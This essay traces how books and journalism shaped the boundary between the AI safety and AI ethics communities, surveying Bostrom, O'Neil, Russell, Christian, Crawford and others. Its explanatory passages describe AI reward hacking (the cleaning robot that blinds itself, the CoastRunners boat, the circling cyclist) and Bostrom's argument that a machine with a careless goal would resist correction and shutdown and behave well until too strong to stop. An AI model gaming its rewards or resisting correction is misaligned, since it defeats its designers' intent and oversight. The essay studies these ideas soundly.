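# How popular books and journalism shaped the boundaries of AI alignment as a field

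## The two research communities and how a book could change a field

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people intend or value. Researchers dispute which problems the term covers, and therefore who belongs to the field. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more capable than people. Since then, authors and reporters have been explaining the dangers of AI to general readers. Some presented unfair decisions, unreliable machines and human catastrophe as one problem, while others presented them as separate problems competing for attention. It is unclear whether these accounts changed what researchers study or described a change already under way.

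### Four kinds of problem

Fairness researchers study whether automated decisions treat groups or individuals justly, often by comparing statistics between groups. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) cite a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which does badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its mistakes. Some of the researchers had run into this problem while training such systems.

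Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of society or beyond. For example, an AI model could give a terrorist the missing steps for making a biological weapon. Existential risk is the subset of catastrophic risk that threatens humanity's survival or long-term future.

Alignment failures arise when a system pursues something other than what people wanted from it. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose designers reward it for an office free of mess. The robot might disable its vision so that it finds no mess, and collect the reward while the office stays dirty.

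### Two communities

The AI ethics community works mainly on the harms of AI in use, such as bias, surveillance, poor working conditions and decisions for which nobody is accountable. It grew out of studies of working systems in face analysis, health care and web search, and it draws on critical theory and the social study of science. Since 2018 it has had two main conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reviews the proceedings of both. Typical topics at these conferences include people who cannot appeal against an automated decision, employers who manage staff by algorithm, and companies that collect data without consent.

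The AI safety community works mainly on loss of control, misuse and catastrophe from increasingly capable AI. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) traces the worry to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* begins its account of the modern field with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and whose writings drew in many of today's prominent researchers. In 2003 Bostrom gave the field a famous thought experiment about a machine that single-mindedly makes paperclips. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for the subject at Berkeley. Much of the work now happens at AI companies and at non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Many of the non-profits' donors have ties to effective altruism,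 a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning.

Safety researchers ask whether a model might deceive its makers, how people could supervise a system more capable than they are, and what a neural network computes internally. They often post results on preprint servers or on two web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Apollo's chief executive told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is too slow for the field. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) described AI safety as a nascent community without an independent conference, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to it alone. Safety researchers do publish at the large general conferences on machine learning and language processing. Silva and Oduro identified 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences between 2020 and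 2025, only 63 of them at ethics venues.

Outsiders easily miss the division between AI ethics and AI safety. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a talk that the quantum-computing researcher Scott Aaronson gave in November 2022, soon after joining OpenAI to work on safety. Months earlier, Aaronson had thought the two terms were near synonyms, but he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Their papers are rarely openly hostile, and most ignore the other field. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) warn that the two-camp picture is partly a caricature, because the camps overlap and disagree internally, and many people fit neither.

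### A technical definition of the field

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did much to set the field's early technical agenda. In it, Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley focused on what they called accidents, in which a designer has an objective in mind but the system produces harmful and unexpected results. They sorted five problems by where the design goes wrong and illustrated them with a cleaning robot.

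| Where the design goes wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase in order to clean faster |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Disable its vision so that it sees no mess |
| The objective is right but too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
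| The objective is right but learning goes wrong | Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| The objective is right but learning goes wrong | Robustness to distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaner in an office |

None of these problems has an easy fix. Designers could protect the vase by penalising the robot for every difference between the room's current state and its starting state, but the robot would then also resist changes that people make.

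Formally, robustness concerns a system that learns from examples that follow one probability distribution, p₀, and then meets inputs that follow another, p\*. The system should usually perform well on p\* and detect when it is performing badly. If the relation between an input x and the right answer y stays the same, so that p₀(y|x) = p\*(y|x), engineers can weight each training example by p\*(x)/p₀(x) and estimate from the old data how the system will do on the new. But they usually have few or no right answers for the new inputs, so they cannot test this assumption, and the system may fail without warning.

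Amodei and colleagues cited *Superintelligence* for the extreme scenarios that filled much of the public discussion, and thought these could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They wrote that they "strongly support" work on fairness, but listed it near the end among related problems, with privacy, security and transparency. AI safety, as they framed it, therefore included robustness and the badly specified objectives that worried Bostrom, but treated fairness as a neighboring subject. They expected safety work to help with both short-term and long-term risks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems to real-world cases to look for difficulties that such frameworks do not adequately address.

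### Does safety simply mean preventing harm?

Fairness research is not obviously separate from AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) begin with the simplest definition available, which they call the Safety Conception. Under it, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. Research on bias, misinformation and privacy then belongs as clearly as research on rogue machines. The definition can exclude a study of whether an authority may legitimately decide by algorithm, or of what justice requires for people whom a system has already wronged, because such a study need not aim to reduce harm.

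The two philosophers think many safety researchers would probably accept this definition, yet the field often behaves as if it were false. One tendency is to define safety in terms of catastrophes from future systems. The AI Alignment Forum, for instance, says it exists foremost because misaligned powerful AIs may pose the greatest risk our civilisation has ever faced. The other tendency is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems and manages their risks. That view includes most work on robustness but excludes Bostrom's philosophical arguments about what intelligent machines would have reason to do, as well as many proposals about regulation.

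One argument for the broad definition is that social and catastrophic harms can have the same cause, which is harder to see when they are studied separately. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the text it learned from. Another argument is that a field that considers only future catastrophes automatically overlooks some useful projects and experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want conferences to accept both kinds of research and companies to stop keeping separate ethics and safety teams.

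Supporters of a shared definition say that work on catastrophe would get whatever priority its merits earned. This seems too quick, because the communities disagree about those merits, and a shared definition would not settle their differences over either the risk or the values involved. As Bristow and colleagues describe the dispute, safety researchers generally expect that continued development will eventually make uncontrollable machines possible, while ethics researchers think the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Safety researchers also tend to count everyone's interests, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers tend to give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

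Any count of the field also depends on the definition used. ETO's *How we define AI safety* explains that ETO, which tracks research trends, had to write its own definition because there was no authoritative journal or accepted standard. Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition that follows AI companies' own safety frameworks, and they put the robustness of ordinary systems in a separate category. By their count, safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition that includes robustness.

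Even the narrow class contains little directly about catastrophe. Only 28 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers deal mainly with controlling or detecting scheming systems, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Conference proceedings miss much of what safety researchers post elsewhere, so the true volume is larger. Still, Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* reports that a separate review, which also covered journals, likewise found very few papers on extinction and many on engineering and cybersecurity.

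### Boundary work, framing and the distraction claim

Sociologists use the term "boundary work" for the arguments and practices by which people decide what and who belongs to a field. Thomas Gieryn introduced the term in a 1983 article on how scientists separate science from non-science, and later studies such as *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) cite it. In AI, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see boundary work in disputes over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, which venues confer status, and which descriptions of a problem deserve funding. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with, and which experts politicians consult.

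Officials and legislators draw such lines too. Wang compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination and bias as matters of safety, with California's 2024 bill SB 1047, which dealt mainly with models that might cause mass casualties or huge financial damage. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes how "safety" has come to cover matters such as mental wellbeing, with benefits and costs for research.

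Framing is the choice of which causes, victims and remedies an account makes prominent. If a program refuses someone a loan because of bias in its data, calling this discrimination suggests holding the lender responsible under the law, while calling it misalignment suggests having an engineer repair the program. Bristow and colleagues consider "misalignment" a euphemism in such cases. By contrast, Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, used the vocabulary of Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023 to draw attention to a different victim. Speaking of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, Harris asked, "is that not existential for her?"

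The most divisive frame is the distraction claim, which holds that attention to existential risk draws money, talent and political effort away from harms that AI already causes. On this view, those harms fall hardest on marginalised groups, who must wait for redress while others prepare for speculative dangers.

Roytburg and Miller regard the distraction claim as one of two arguments behind the division between the communities. The other comes from critics on the engineering side, who find AI ethics recommendations too vague to build into a system. Some safety researchers deny that existential risk gets the larger share of resources. Others compare an exclusive concern with present-day bias to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The distraction claim is partly empirical because it assumes that a gain for one cause is a loss for the other, and experiments and funding records can test that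 assumption.

### Telling influence from coincidence

Popular writers offer ways to frame AI alignment, but researchers, funders and conference committees do most of the work of setting the field's boundaries, so a book has to reach them to change the field. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe a hypothetical computer science student whose path they consider close to real careers. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* there, moves on to the web forums and ends up building language models at a technology company. A book might also persuade a donor, or provoke specialists into answering it.

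Three questions help separate influence from coincidence. Did the change follow the publication? Is there documented evidence linking the two, such as a researcher's own testimony or a funder's stated reasons? Would the change probably have happened anyway?

Timing alone is weak evidence that a book caused a rise in research. Silva and Oduro counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024. Any bestseller or magazine feature from early 2023 came before that increase, but so did two other events. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

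*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* offers mixed evidence of *Superintelligence*'s influence. It appeared two years after the book and cites it, and one of its authors, Paul Christiano, had a 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute. The book could have influenced the paper, but the citation shows only that the authors knew of it, and the grant might have come without it. Amodei and colleagues also gave their own reasons for expecting accidents to matter more. Reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards, was showing promise, and AI systems were becoming more complex and more autonomous. Those reasons would have held without Bostrom's book, so it deserves credit for at most some of the interest and perhaps some of the money.

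Technical progress of this kind is a rival explanation for almost every change in the field, because each advance makes old worries easier to study and harder to dismiss. ChatGPT's release is another, and Wang dates the growing focus on safety in AI policy from it. A third is funders' existing plans, since donors in effective altruism took up AI risk early. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, backed organisations, research and media sympathetic to the cause, until the FTX exchange went bankrupt that year. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to transformative AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which reported the figure. When one donor funds both the research and the journalism about it, both can grow without either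 causing the other.

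## What the popular books put inside the alignment problem

By 2016 general readers had two largely unrelated warnings about AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was about machines that might one day end human history, and *Weapons of Math Destruction*, by the mathematician and former hedge-fund analyst Cathy O'Neil, was about software already used to grade teachers and sort job applicants. The writer Brian Christian, who began his own book that year, told Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, that each author had in effect pulled a fire alarm. He wanted to describe how people were responding to these warnings.

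Four more books had appeared by 2021: *Life 3.0* (2017) by the physicist Max Tegmark, Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), and *Atlas of AI* (2021) by Kate Crawford, who studies the politics of technology. After ChatGPT's release, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI Snake Oil* (2024). Three more followed in 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *The AI Con* by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, and *Empire of AI* by the journalist Karen Hao.

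| Book | Main harms | Cause | Whose expertise counts | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Extinction, permanent loss of control | A superintelligent machine with the wrong goal | Philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists | Solve the control problem first |
| O'Neil, 2016 | Unfair decisions about work, credit, schooling and punishment | Secret models that serve their owners at others' expense | Data scientists, and people whom the models score | Audits, law, a professional oath |
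| Tegmark, 2017 | Faulty systems, weapons, job losses, loss of control | Machines whose goals differ from ours | AI researchers, with wide public debate | Safety research, agreement on goals |
| Russell, 2019 | Misuse, job losses, loss of control | Machines that pursue fixed objectives | AI researchers, with help from the human sciences | Machines that are unsure what people want |
| Christian, 2020 | Bias, opaque decisions, bad rewards, loss of control | Systems that optimise something other than what people meant | Machine-learning researchers, psychologists | Better data, transparency, learning from people |
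| Crawford, 2021 | Mining, bad working conditions, surveillance, biased categories | Concentrated corporate and state power | Social scientists, workers, affected communities | Refusal and political campaigns |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024 | Failed predictions, misuse, exaggerated claims | Products that cannot work, and institutions that buy them | Computer scientists, specialists in each field of use | Regulation, stronger institutions |
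| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Extinction | Training that cannot reliably instil any chosen goal | Alignment theorists | An international halt |
| Bender and Hanna, 2025 | Worse jobs and public services, taking of creative work | Hype that benefits companies | Linguists, sociologists, workers | Ridicule, refusal, regulation, union bargaining |
| Hao, 2025 | Exploited data workers, use of water and energy, concentrated power | Companies that expand as empires did | Reporters, workers, affected communities | Wider control of data, knowledge and resources |

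### Bostrom and O'Neil

Bostrom's argument has two main premises. One is that intelligence and goals are independent, so an extremely capable machine could have almost any final goal, including a worthless one. The other is that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to stay switched on, keep its goal unchanged and gather resources. A superintelligent machine with a carelessly chosen goal would therefore resist correction, and it might behave well until it was too strong to stop. If its goal were to make people smile, it might then paralyse their faces into grins.

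*Superintelligence* barely discusses discrimination by existing software, although it does discuss mass unemployment. Bostrom also separates conflicts between people from conflicts with machines. An AI's developers may serve their own interests instead of their sponsor's, but he regards this as an old problem that managers already have tools to address. He sees the new problem as a machine failing to serve the project that built it.

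O'Neil looked for models that their subjects cannot inspect, operate on a large scale and damage lives. In some of her cases, a measure stops reflecting what it is supposed to measure. The magazine *U.S. News* ranked American colleges partly by their students' test scores, and colleges then tried to raise those scores. Baylor University paid for students it had already admitted to retake an entrance exam, which could raise its average without improving anyone's education. The university's behavior is close to what Amodei and colleagues called reward hacking in AI systems.

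In other cases in O'Neil's book, the software did what its users wanted. For-profit colleges used targeted advertising to find poor and desperate people and sell them expensive courses of doubtful value. Stating the colleges' objective better would have made matters worse, so O'Neil's remedies include audits and stronger laws.

### Tegmark and Russell

Tegmark gave a chapter to the near future before moving on to superintelligence and the distant fate of life in the cosmos. The chapter covers software failures, autonomous weapons, lost jobs and robot judges, and the passage on judges mentions a 2016 study that found racial bias in software for predicting reoffending. The book's central problem, though, is how to make a future machine learn, adopt and keep our goals. In *Prometheus Wired*, Impett connects Tegmark's approach to AI with his earlier belief that matter and life are fundamentally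 mathematical. Impett also cites the computer scientist Alan Blackwell's point that we can bring computers and humans closer together either by making machines more like humans or by making humans more like machines.

Russell came closer to a single diagnosis. He blamed what he called the standard model of AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and judge it by how well it achieves that objective. Social media already showed the danger, because an algorithm that maximises clicks can succeed by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict.

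Russell applied the same diagnosis to a notorious case of bias in 2015, when Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas. He suggested that the engineers had probably treated all labelling mistakes as equally bad, though plainly neither Google nor anyone else believed they were. With n labels there are n(n − 1) ways to mislabel something, so a system with thousands of labels can make millions of different mistakes, and nobody could write down how bad each one would be. He wanted machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour.

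Misuse fits this diagnosis less easily, and Russell discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons in a separate chapter. David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, reviewed the book for *Nature* and, as quoted by the review aggregator Book Marks, praised the incisive account of misuse "at the book's heart". But he did not believe that a "second intelligent species" was coming, and he found Russell's account of intelligence inconsistent. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected in the *New York Times* that a machine with general intelligence would also have common sense and social judgment.

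On the safety side, Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible* valued the book partly because a leading computer scientist was willing to publish it, which the review treated as proof that top scientists took AI safety seriously.

### Christian's common cause

Christian began his research with a hunch that AI safety and the study of fairness, accountability and transparency were one project. He interviewed about 100 people, and told Wiblin and Harris that roughly half agreed and half did not. That count is his own recollection, and he did not seek out people who thought advanced AI was impossible or a century away. Dario Amodei, lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, agreed very early and said people underrated how closely the two were related, even at a technical level. The book thus gave a wide audience a view that some researchers already held and others rejected.

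SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, quotes Brian Christian's definition of the alignment problem: how to ensure that models "capture our norms and values, understand what we mean or intend" and do what we want. Ezra Klein, in The New York Times' *If ‘All Models Are Wrong,’ Why Do We Give Them So Much Power?* (2021), traced the phrase to economics, where it described systems and incentives that fail to produce what their makers want.

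Let U be what people care about and V the measurable stand-in that engineers give a system. The system searches for whatever scores highest on V. This works while a high V goes with a high U, and fails when the search reaches a case where V is high but U is low. Each of the three parts of Christian's book, "Prophecy", "Agency" and "Normativity", has its own version of this gap between U and V.

#### Biased data

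The first part deals with systems that predict or classify, which usually learn by reducing their average error on past examples. If 1% of the faces in a training set belong to one group and the system gets 30% of them wrong, those mistakes add only 0.3 percentage points to the overall error, so training does little to remove them. Here V is average accuracy, while U includes accuracy for everyone.

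Adding more photographs of the neglected group often helps, but it doesn't determine which mistakes matter. Google's software labeled some Black people as gorillas, and it had also confused some white people with dogs and seals. Only the history of racism, which the labels don't record, makes the first mistake so much worse. *Wired* reported that in 2018 Google was still simply blocking the label "gorilla".

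Language models raise a harder problem. The models in Christian's book represent each word as a list of numbers, which people can add and subtract. Starting from "doctor", taking away "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly "nurse". The model has accurately learned how people write, but an employer who uses it to sort job applications wants to know who would do the job well. The Bayesian Investor blog's *Book review* (2021) points out that the repairs are messy. One method for removing gender from words made "grandmothered in" as acceptable as "grandfathered in", and whether "rabbi" should be gender-neutral depends on the branch of Judaism. In cases like these, someone has to decide what U is before anyone can correct V.

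Christian's clearest medical example, reproduced in Rohin Shah's review of *The Alignment Problem* (2020), is about pneumonia. Researchers wanted to predict which patients were at low risk and could go home for treatment. One of them, Richard Ambrosino, noticed that a simple model had learned the strange rule that patients with asthma were low-risk. The doctors explained that the pattern was probably real, because hospitals considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia patients that they sent those patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved them.

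The model had estimated P(death | patient, usual care), but the hospital needed P(death | patient, sent home). For patients with asthma these were very different, and a more accurate estimate of the first would not have supplied the second. Ambrosino's colleague Rich Caruana realised that his own neural network must have learned the same rule, but nobody could see it in the network. Twenty years later, using models that were both powerful and readable, he found that the data also made chest pain, heart disease and being over 100 appear to lower a patient's risk of death.

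A similar gap exists in criminal justice. Software such as COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending, learns from arrest records, an imperfect measure of crime.

#### Badly chosen rewards

The second part covers systems that act and learn by reinforcement from the points they earn. Designers rarely manage to write a rule that rewards only what they intended. For example, an OpenAI system playing the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race.

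Christian gave Wiblin and Harris another example, from Denmark in the 1990s. Researchers wanted a simulated rider to cycle to a destination. The rider would almost never get there by chance, so they added points for every move towards the destination. After a long weekend, they found the rider cycling in circles as fast as it could, because it earned points on the half of each circle that led towards the destination and lost none on the half that led away.

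Here there is a mathematical repair. Give every position s a value Φ(s), which is higher nearer the goal, and reward a move from s to s′ with Φ(s′) − Φ(s). On a circular route through s₀, s₁, s₂ and back to s₀, the rewards are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₂)] = 0,

so riding in circles earns nothing. Russell and two colleagues proved in 1999 that bonuses of this kind leave the best strategy unchanged, with a small adjustment if later rewards count for less. The result tells designers how to add hints safely. It cannot tell them whether the original goal was the right one.

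A different experiment in this part does more to connect today's errors with future ones. The computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman filled a simulated world with creatures whose likes and dislikes evolved over generations and who also learned during their own lives. Trees gave shelter from predators, so a liking for trees spread, and it served the creatures well while they were not very good at acting on it. But as individual creatures got better at obtaining what they liked, they stopped leaving the trees and starved. By then they had already reproduced, so evolution never corrected the fault.

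If that pattern holds generally, a harmless flaw in V may become dangerous simply because the system improves. Shah considers the creatures an example of what safety researchers call inner misalignment, in which a system acquires a goal different from the one its training selected for. Shah also notes in his review that Christian does not always make such connections explicit in this part, so a knowledgeable reader has to supply them. The three parts therefore form less of a continuous proof than the definition suggests.

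#### Loss of control

The third part covers ways a machine could learn U from people. A good backflip is very hard to define with a formula but easy to recognise, so researchers repeatedly showed people two clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. After about an hour of these answers, the robot could do one. In inverse reward design, another method, the machine treats even an explicit reward as evidence of what its designers wanted, and checks with them when it meets a situation they probably did not foresee.

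Uncertainty of this sort is also the proposed answer to Bostrom's fear that a machine would resist being switched off. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 2, and switching off has a value of 0. A well-informed person would allow the plan if it were good and stop it if it were bad, so letting that person decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. In general, if U is the plan's value to people, E[max(U, 0)] is never less than max(E[U], 0), so the machine never does worse by leaving the switch to that person.

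The result depends on how good the person's judgment is. If the person decided by tossing a coin, the value of asking would fall to 1, and the machine would do better to go ahead. Christian gives the example of a driver who, while reaching for a drink, knocks the button that disengages the autopilot. The car should probably ignore it. A machine has to defer enough to avoid the fault that worried Bostrom, but not so readily that it obeys mistakes.

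A penalty for changing the world, like the one that might protect the cleaning robot's vase, can also lead an AI to cancel out the good it does. Safety researchers joke about an AI that cures a patient's cancer and then kills the patient, so that the outcome is the same as it would have been without the cure. Alex Turner's more promising method generates a few random goals and penalises actions that would put them out of reach. It works well in small simulated worlds, but Christian thought it far from obvious that it would work in the real one.

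#### How far the chain reaches

The gap between U and V exists in all three parts, which is why some of the same tools are useful to both communities. A readable model would help a doctor find the asthma rule, and it might help an engineer find a dangerous goal. But the pneumonia model did not act, plan or protect itself. The argument for a loss of control also assumes that future systems will pursue goals over long periods, that being switched off would interfere with those goals, and that the systems will be capable enough to prevent it. The cases of bias make it believable that a system could have a bad objective, but they provide no evidence for these other premises. Support for those has to come from arguments like Bostrom's and from the behaviour of more capable systems.

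Christian drew milder conclusions than Bostrom. He told Wiblin and Harris that he expected gradual progress from familiar methods, that researchers seemed able to align the systems of the time, and that he worried less about deliberate deception than about machines that say whatever works. He also said he put the chapters on bias first partly as an "on-ramp" for readers who had never thought about safety, whom he hoped to persuade with stories rather than debate. That is a good way to teach, but readers who reach existential risk this way may not notice which premises they have accepted.

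### What reviewers made of it

*The Alignment Problem* won praise from both communities, which would have been difficult for *Superintelligence* or *Atlas of AI*. Christian's website quotes Russell and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as well as O'Neil, who calls the book a masterful survey of the fairness community and its limitations. These endorsements are promotional, and O'Neil's is about fairness alone, so it does not show that she accepted the link to existential risk.

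Independent reviews are more informative. The Bayesian Investor blogger, who worries about catastrophe, had expected to dislike a book about present-day problems, believing that most people who write about such problems miss the scale of what could happen. The blogger came to like Christian's book because its arrangement prompts readers to wonder whether today's mistakes are early signs of much larger problems. Shah mainly enjoyed the history of the ideas. Neither reviewer treated the fairness chapters as a distraction, but they also didn't suggest that safety researchers should change what they work on.

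Writing from the ethics side, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum reviewed Christian's and Crawford's books together for *Nature* in *AI — the people and places that make, use and manage it* (2021). She admired both and found them complementary, but her conclusion was closer to Crawford's. She thought technological fixes would not reach the sources of bias and wanted education and social change to address them. She also asked who belongs to the "we" whose values the machines should follow.

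Other reviewers emphasized their own concerns. Publishers Weekly's review, *The Alignment Problem* (2020), focused on face recognition and criminal sentencing, and described one new group of scientists working on both "ethics and safety". The Lieber Institute's review, *Brian Christian’s The Alignment Problem* (2025), presented the book as a warning to supporters of autonomous weapons, with bias as the main danger. Reviewers evidently took up the common frame readily, but they could do so without agreeing on what was most urgent.

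### What the common cause leaves out

According to Roytburg and Miller, the underlying disagreement between safety and ethics researchers is about what causes a failure. Safety researchers often attribute it to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers ask whose objective it was and attribute the failure to an arrangement of people, institutions and machines that perpetuates old inequalities.

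Crawford gave general readers the fullest version of the second diagnosis. She traced AI to lithium mines in Nevada and tin mines in Indonesia, to an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey where people adapt their bodies to the pace of the machines, and to poorly paid workers who label data so that a system appears automatic. Evangelical Focus' *‘Atlas of AI’ by Kate Crawford* (2023) quotes her as saying that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent, since it consists of natural resources, fuel, labour and classifications. The Geneva Observer's *Atlas of AI* calls hers a political book about an extractive industry. Crawford thought that people who expect AI to save the world and people who expect it to destroy the world make the same mistake of locating power in the technology itself.

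Much of this falls outside the gap between U and V. A mining company may poison a river to supply a perfectly aligned computer. Employers have used emotion-recognition software to scan job applicants' faces. The blog post *How AI is made matters, confirms “Atlas of AI”* recounts that Crawford sees behind this software a wish to extract more from people than they are willing to give. The software may well be inaccurate, a problem Christian's account covers, but if it worked perfectly, applicants would have even less privacy. Removing the errors from face recognition likewise makes the harm worse when a government uses it to track a minority.

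Christian also applied the idea of alignment to politics. He told Wiblin and Harris that climate change and inequality are themselves alignment problems, because societies pursue profit or GDP, which match what people care about only up to a point. Wiblin objected that everyone has long known about this mismatch, and that it persists because some groups gain from it and win the political fight, or because nobody can get everyone to cooperate. Christian called the objection "totally fair", which is a large concession, since a better specification helps only when the people in charge want the better outcome.

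He had planned a tenth chapter on machines that serve many people with conflicting wishes, but the book was already 18 months late. The chapter would have led him to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Even a fair method of combining preferences would not settle who owns the machine or whether the owner has to use the method.

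The philosopher Travis LaCroix has since tried to build these matters into the definition. Nyrup (2026), in *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, sets out the proposal, which borrows from the economics of delegation. That field studies the problems that can arise when a principal, such as an employer or client, gives a task to an agent. LaCroix thinks an alignment problem can arise in three ways whenever a person delegates a task to an AI system, even one that isn't superintelligent. First, the system's objective may be a poor stand-in for the person's (bias). Second, the person may lack information about the system (opacity). Third, several people may have different objectives or different access to information (privacy, accountability and environmental damage).

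Nyrup fully accepts the first. He thinks the second stretches the comparison, because a human agent usually knows more about its own conduct than the principal does, while an AI system may have no information about itself. His main objection is to the third. Suppose a child who has never used the technology dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips. Calling her death a delegation problem misses the injustice, which is partly that she had no say in the delegation. Nyrup would reserve the name "alignment problem" for bad objectives and treat it as one part of a wider class of problems.

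That seems the most defensible position. A mismatch between what people meant and what a system optimises accounts for a good deal of unfairness, most reward hacking and one important route to catastrophe. It does not account for exploitation in the supply chain or for a system that does exactly what a harmful owner intends, a case that worries both communities. Christian's definition was useful because it helped engineers see where to look, and a definition wide enough to cover everything would lose that advantage.

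### The books of 2024 and 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor covered discrimination, content moderation and existential risk in one book but denied that they had one cause. In their view, "AI" is a loose name for unrelated technologies, much as "vehicle" covers both bicycles and spacecraft. They most harshly criticized software that predicts what will happen to individual people. In one test, 160 teams received thousands of facts about children and tried to predict outcomes such as school grades. The best results were barely better than those of a simple formula that used four facts. When a person's future is that hard to predict, a better objective will not make the software work. To prevent catastrophe, they preferred defending particular targets, such as computer networks, against any attacker, and gave little weight to aligning future machines.

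Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, kept the idea of misalignment and dropped most of Christian's other material. They argued that engineers grow a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour looks right, without knowing what goals the process has produced. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. An AI could also end up pursuing something its training never aimed at, as Ackley and Littman's creatures did. In Christian's sorcerer's-apprentice stories, people get exactly what they asked for, but Yudkowsky and Soares thought people would not get even that. They therefore wanted governments to stop the work everywhere.

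Critics disagreed even about how to review such a book. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* treated the truth of the central claim as the only question that mattered. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, also asked what purpose the claim serves. He divided AI's risks into observable ones, such as lost jobs, bias and concentrated power, and speculative ones, such as misaligned superintelligence. He argued that talk of the speculative risks distracts from the observable ones and helps dominant companies present themselves as the only credible guardians. He listed both effects as observable but did not measure whether any money or attention had shifted. His technical case is also weaker now, because it relied partly on the observation that human researchers had made every major advance in AI design, and AI systems now do a growing share of the leading laboratories'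 research.

Bender and Hanna rejected both the promise and the fear of superintelligence as hype from the same source and advised readers to respond with questions and ridicule. Hao covered the dispute in a history of OpenAI, where fear of dangerous AI and eagerness to build it first often motivated the same actions. Her reporting on Kenyan data workers is especially hard to fit into a single cause. The workers read descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could train a filter to keep such material out of its products, and some suffered lasting distress. The harm came from how the company made its models behave more as people wanted.

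The 2025 books separate the problems more sharply than those of 2019 and 2020 did. Russell and Christian had both used cases of bias to make a point about future machines, whereas one 2025 book was almost wholly about extinction and another treated extinction as a sales pitch. The split was not new, though. Bostrom and O'Neil had written about separate problems before anyone tried to connect them, and Crawford had rejected the terms of the existential debate in 2021. *The Alignment Problem* therefore looks more like an exception than the end of a period of agreement. Its timing also mattered, because Christian delivered the manuscript in October 2019, when a general reader could still meet both subjects as news about research. By 2025 AI companies were among the most valuable in the world, and a writer who described their products as dangerously powerful could seem to be advertising them.

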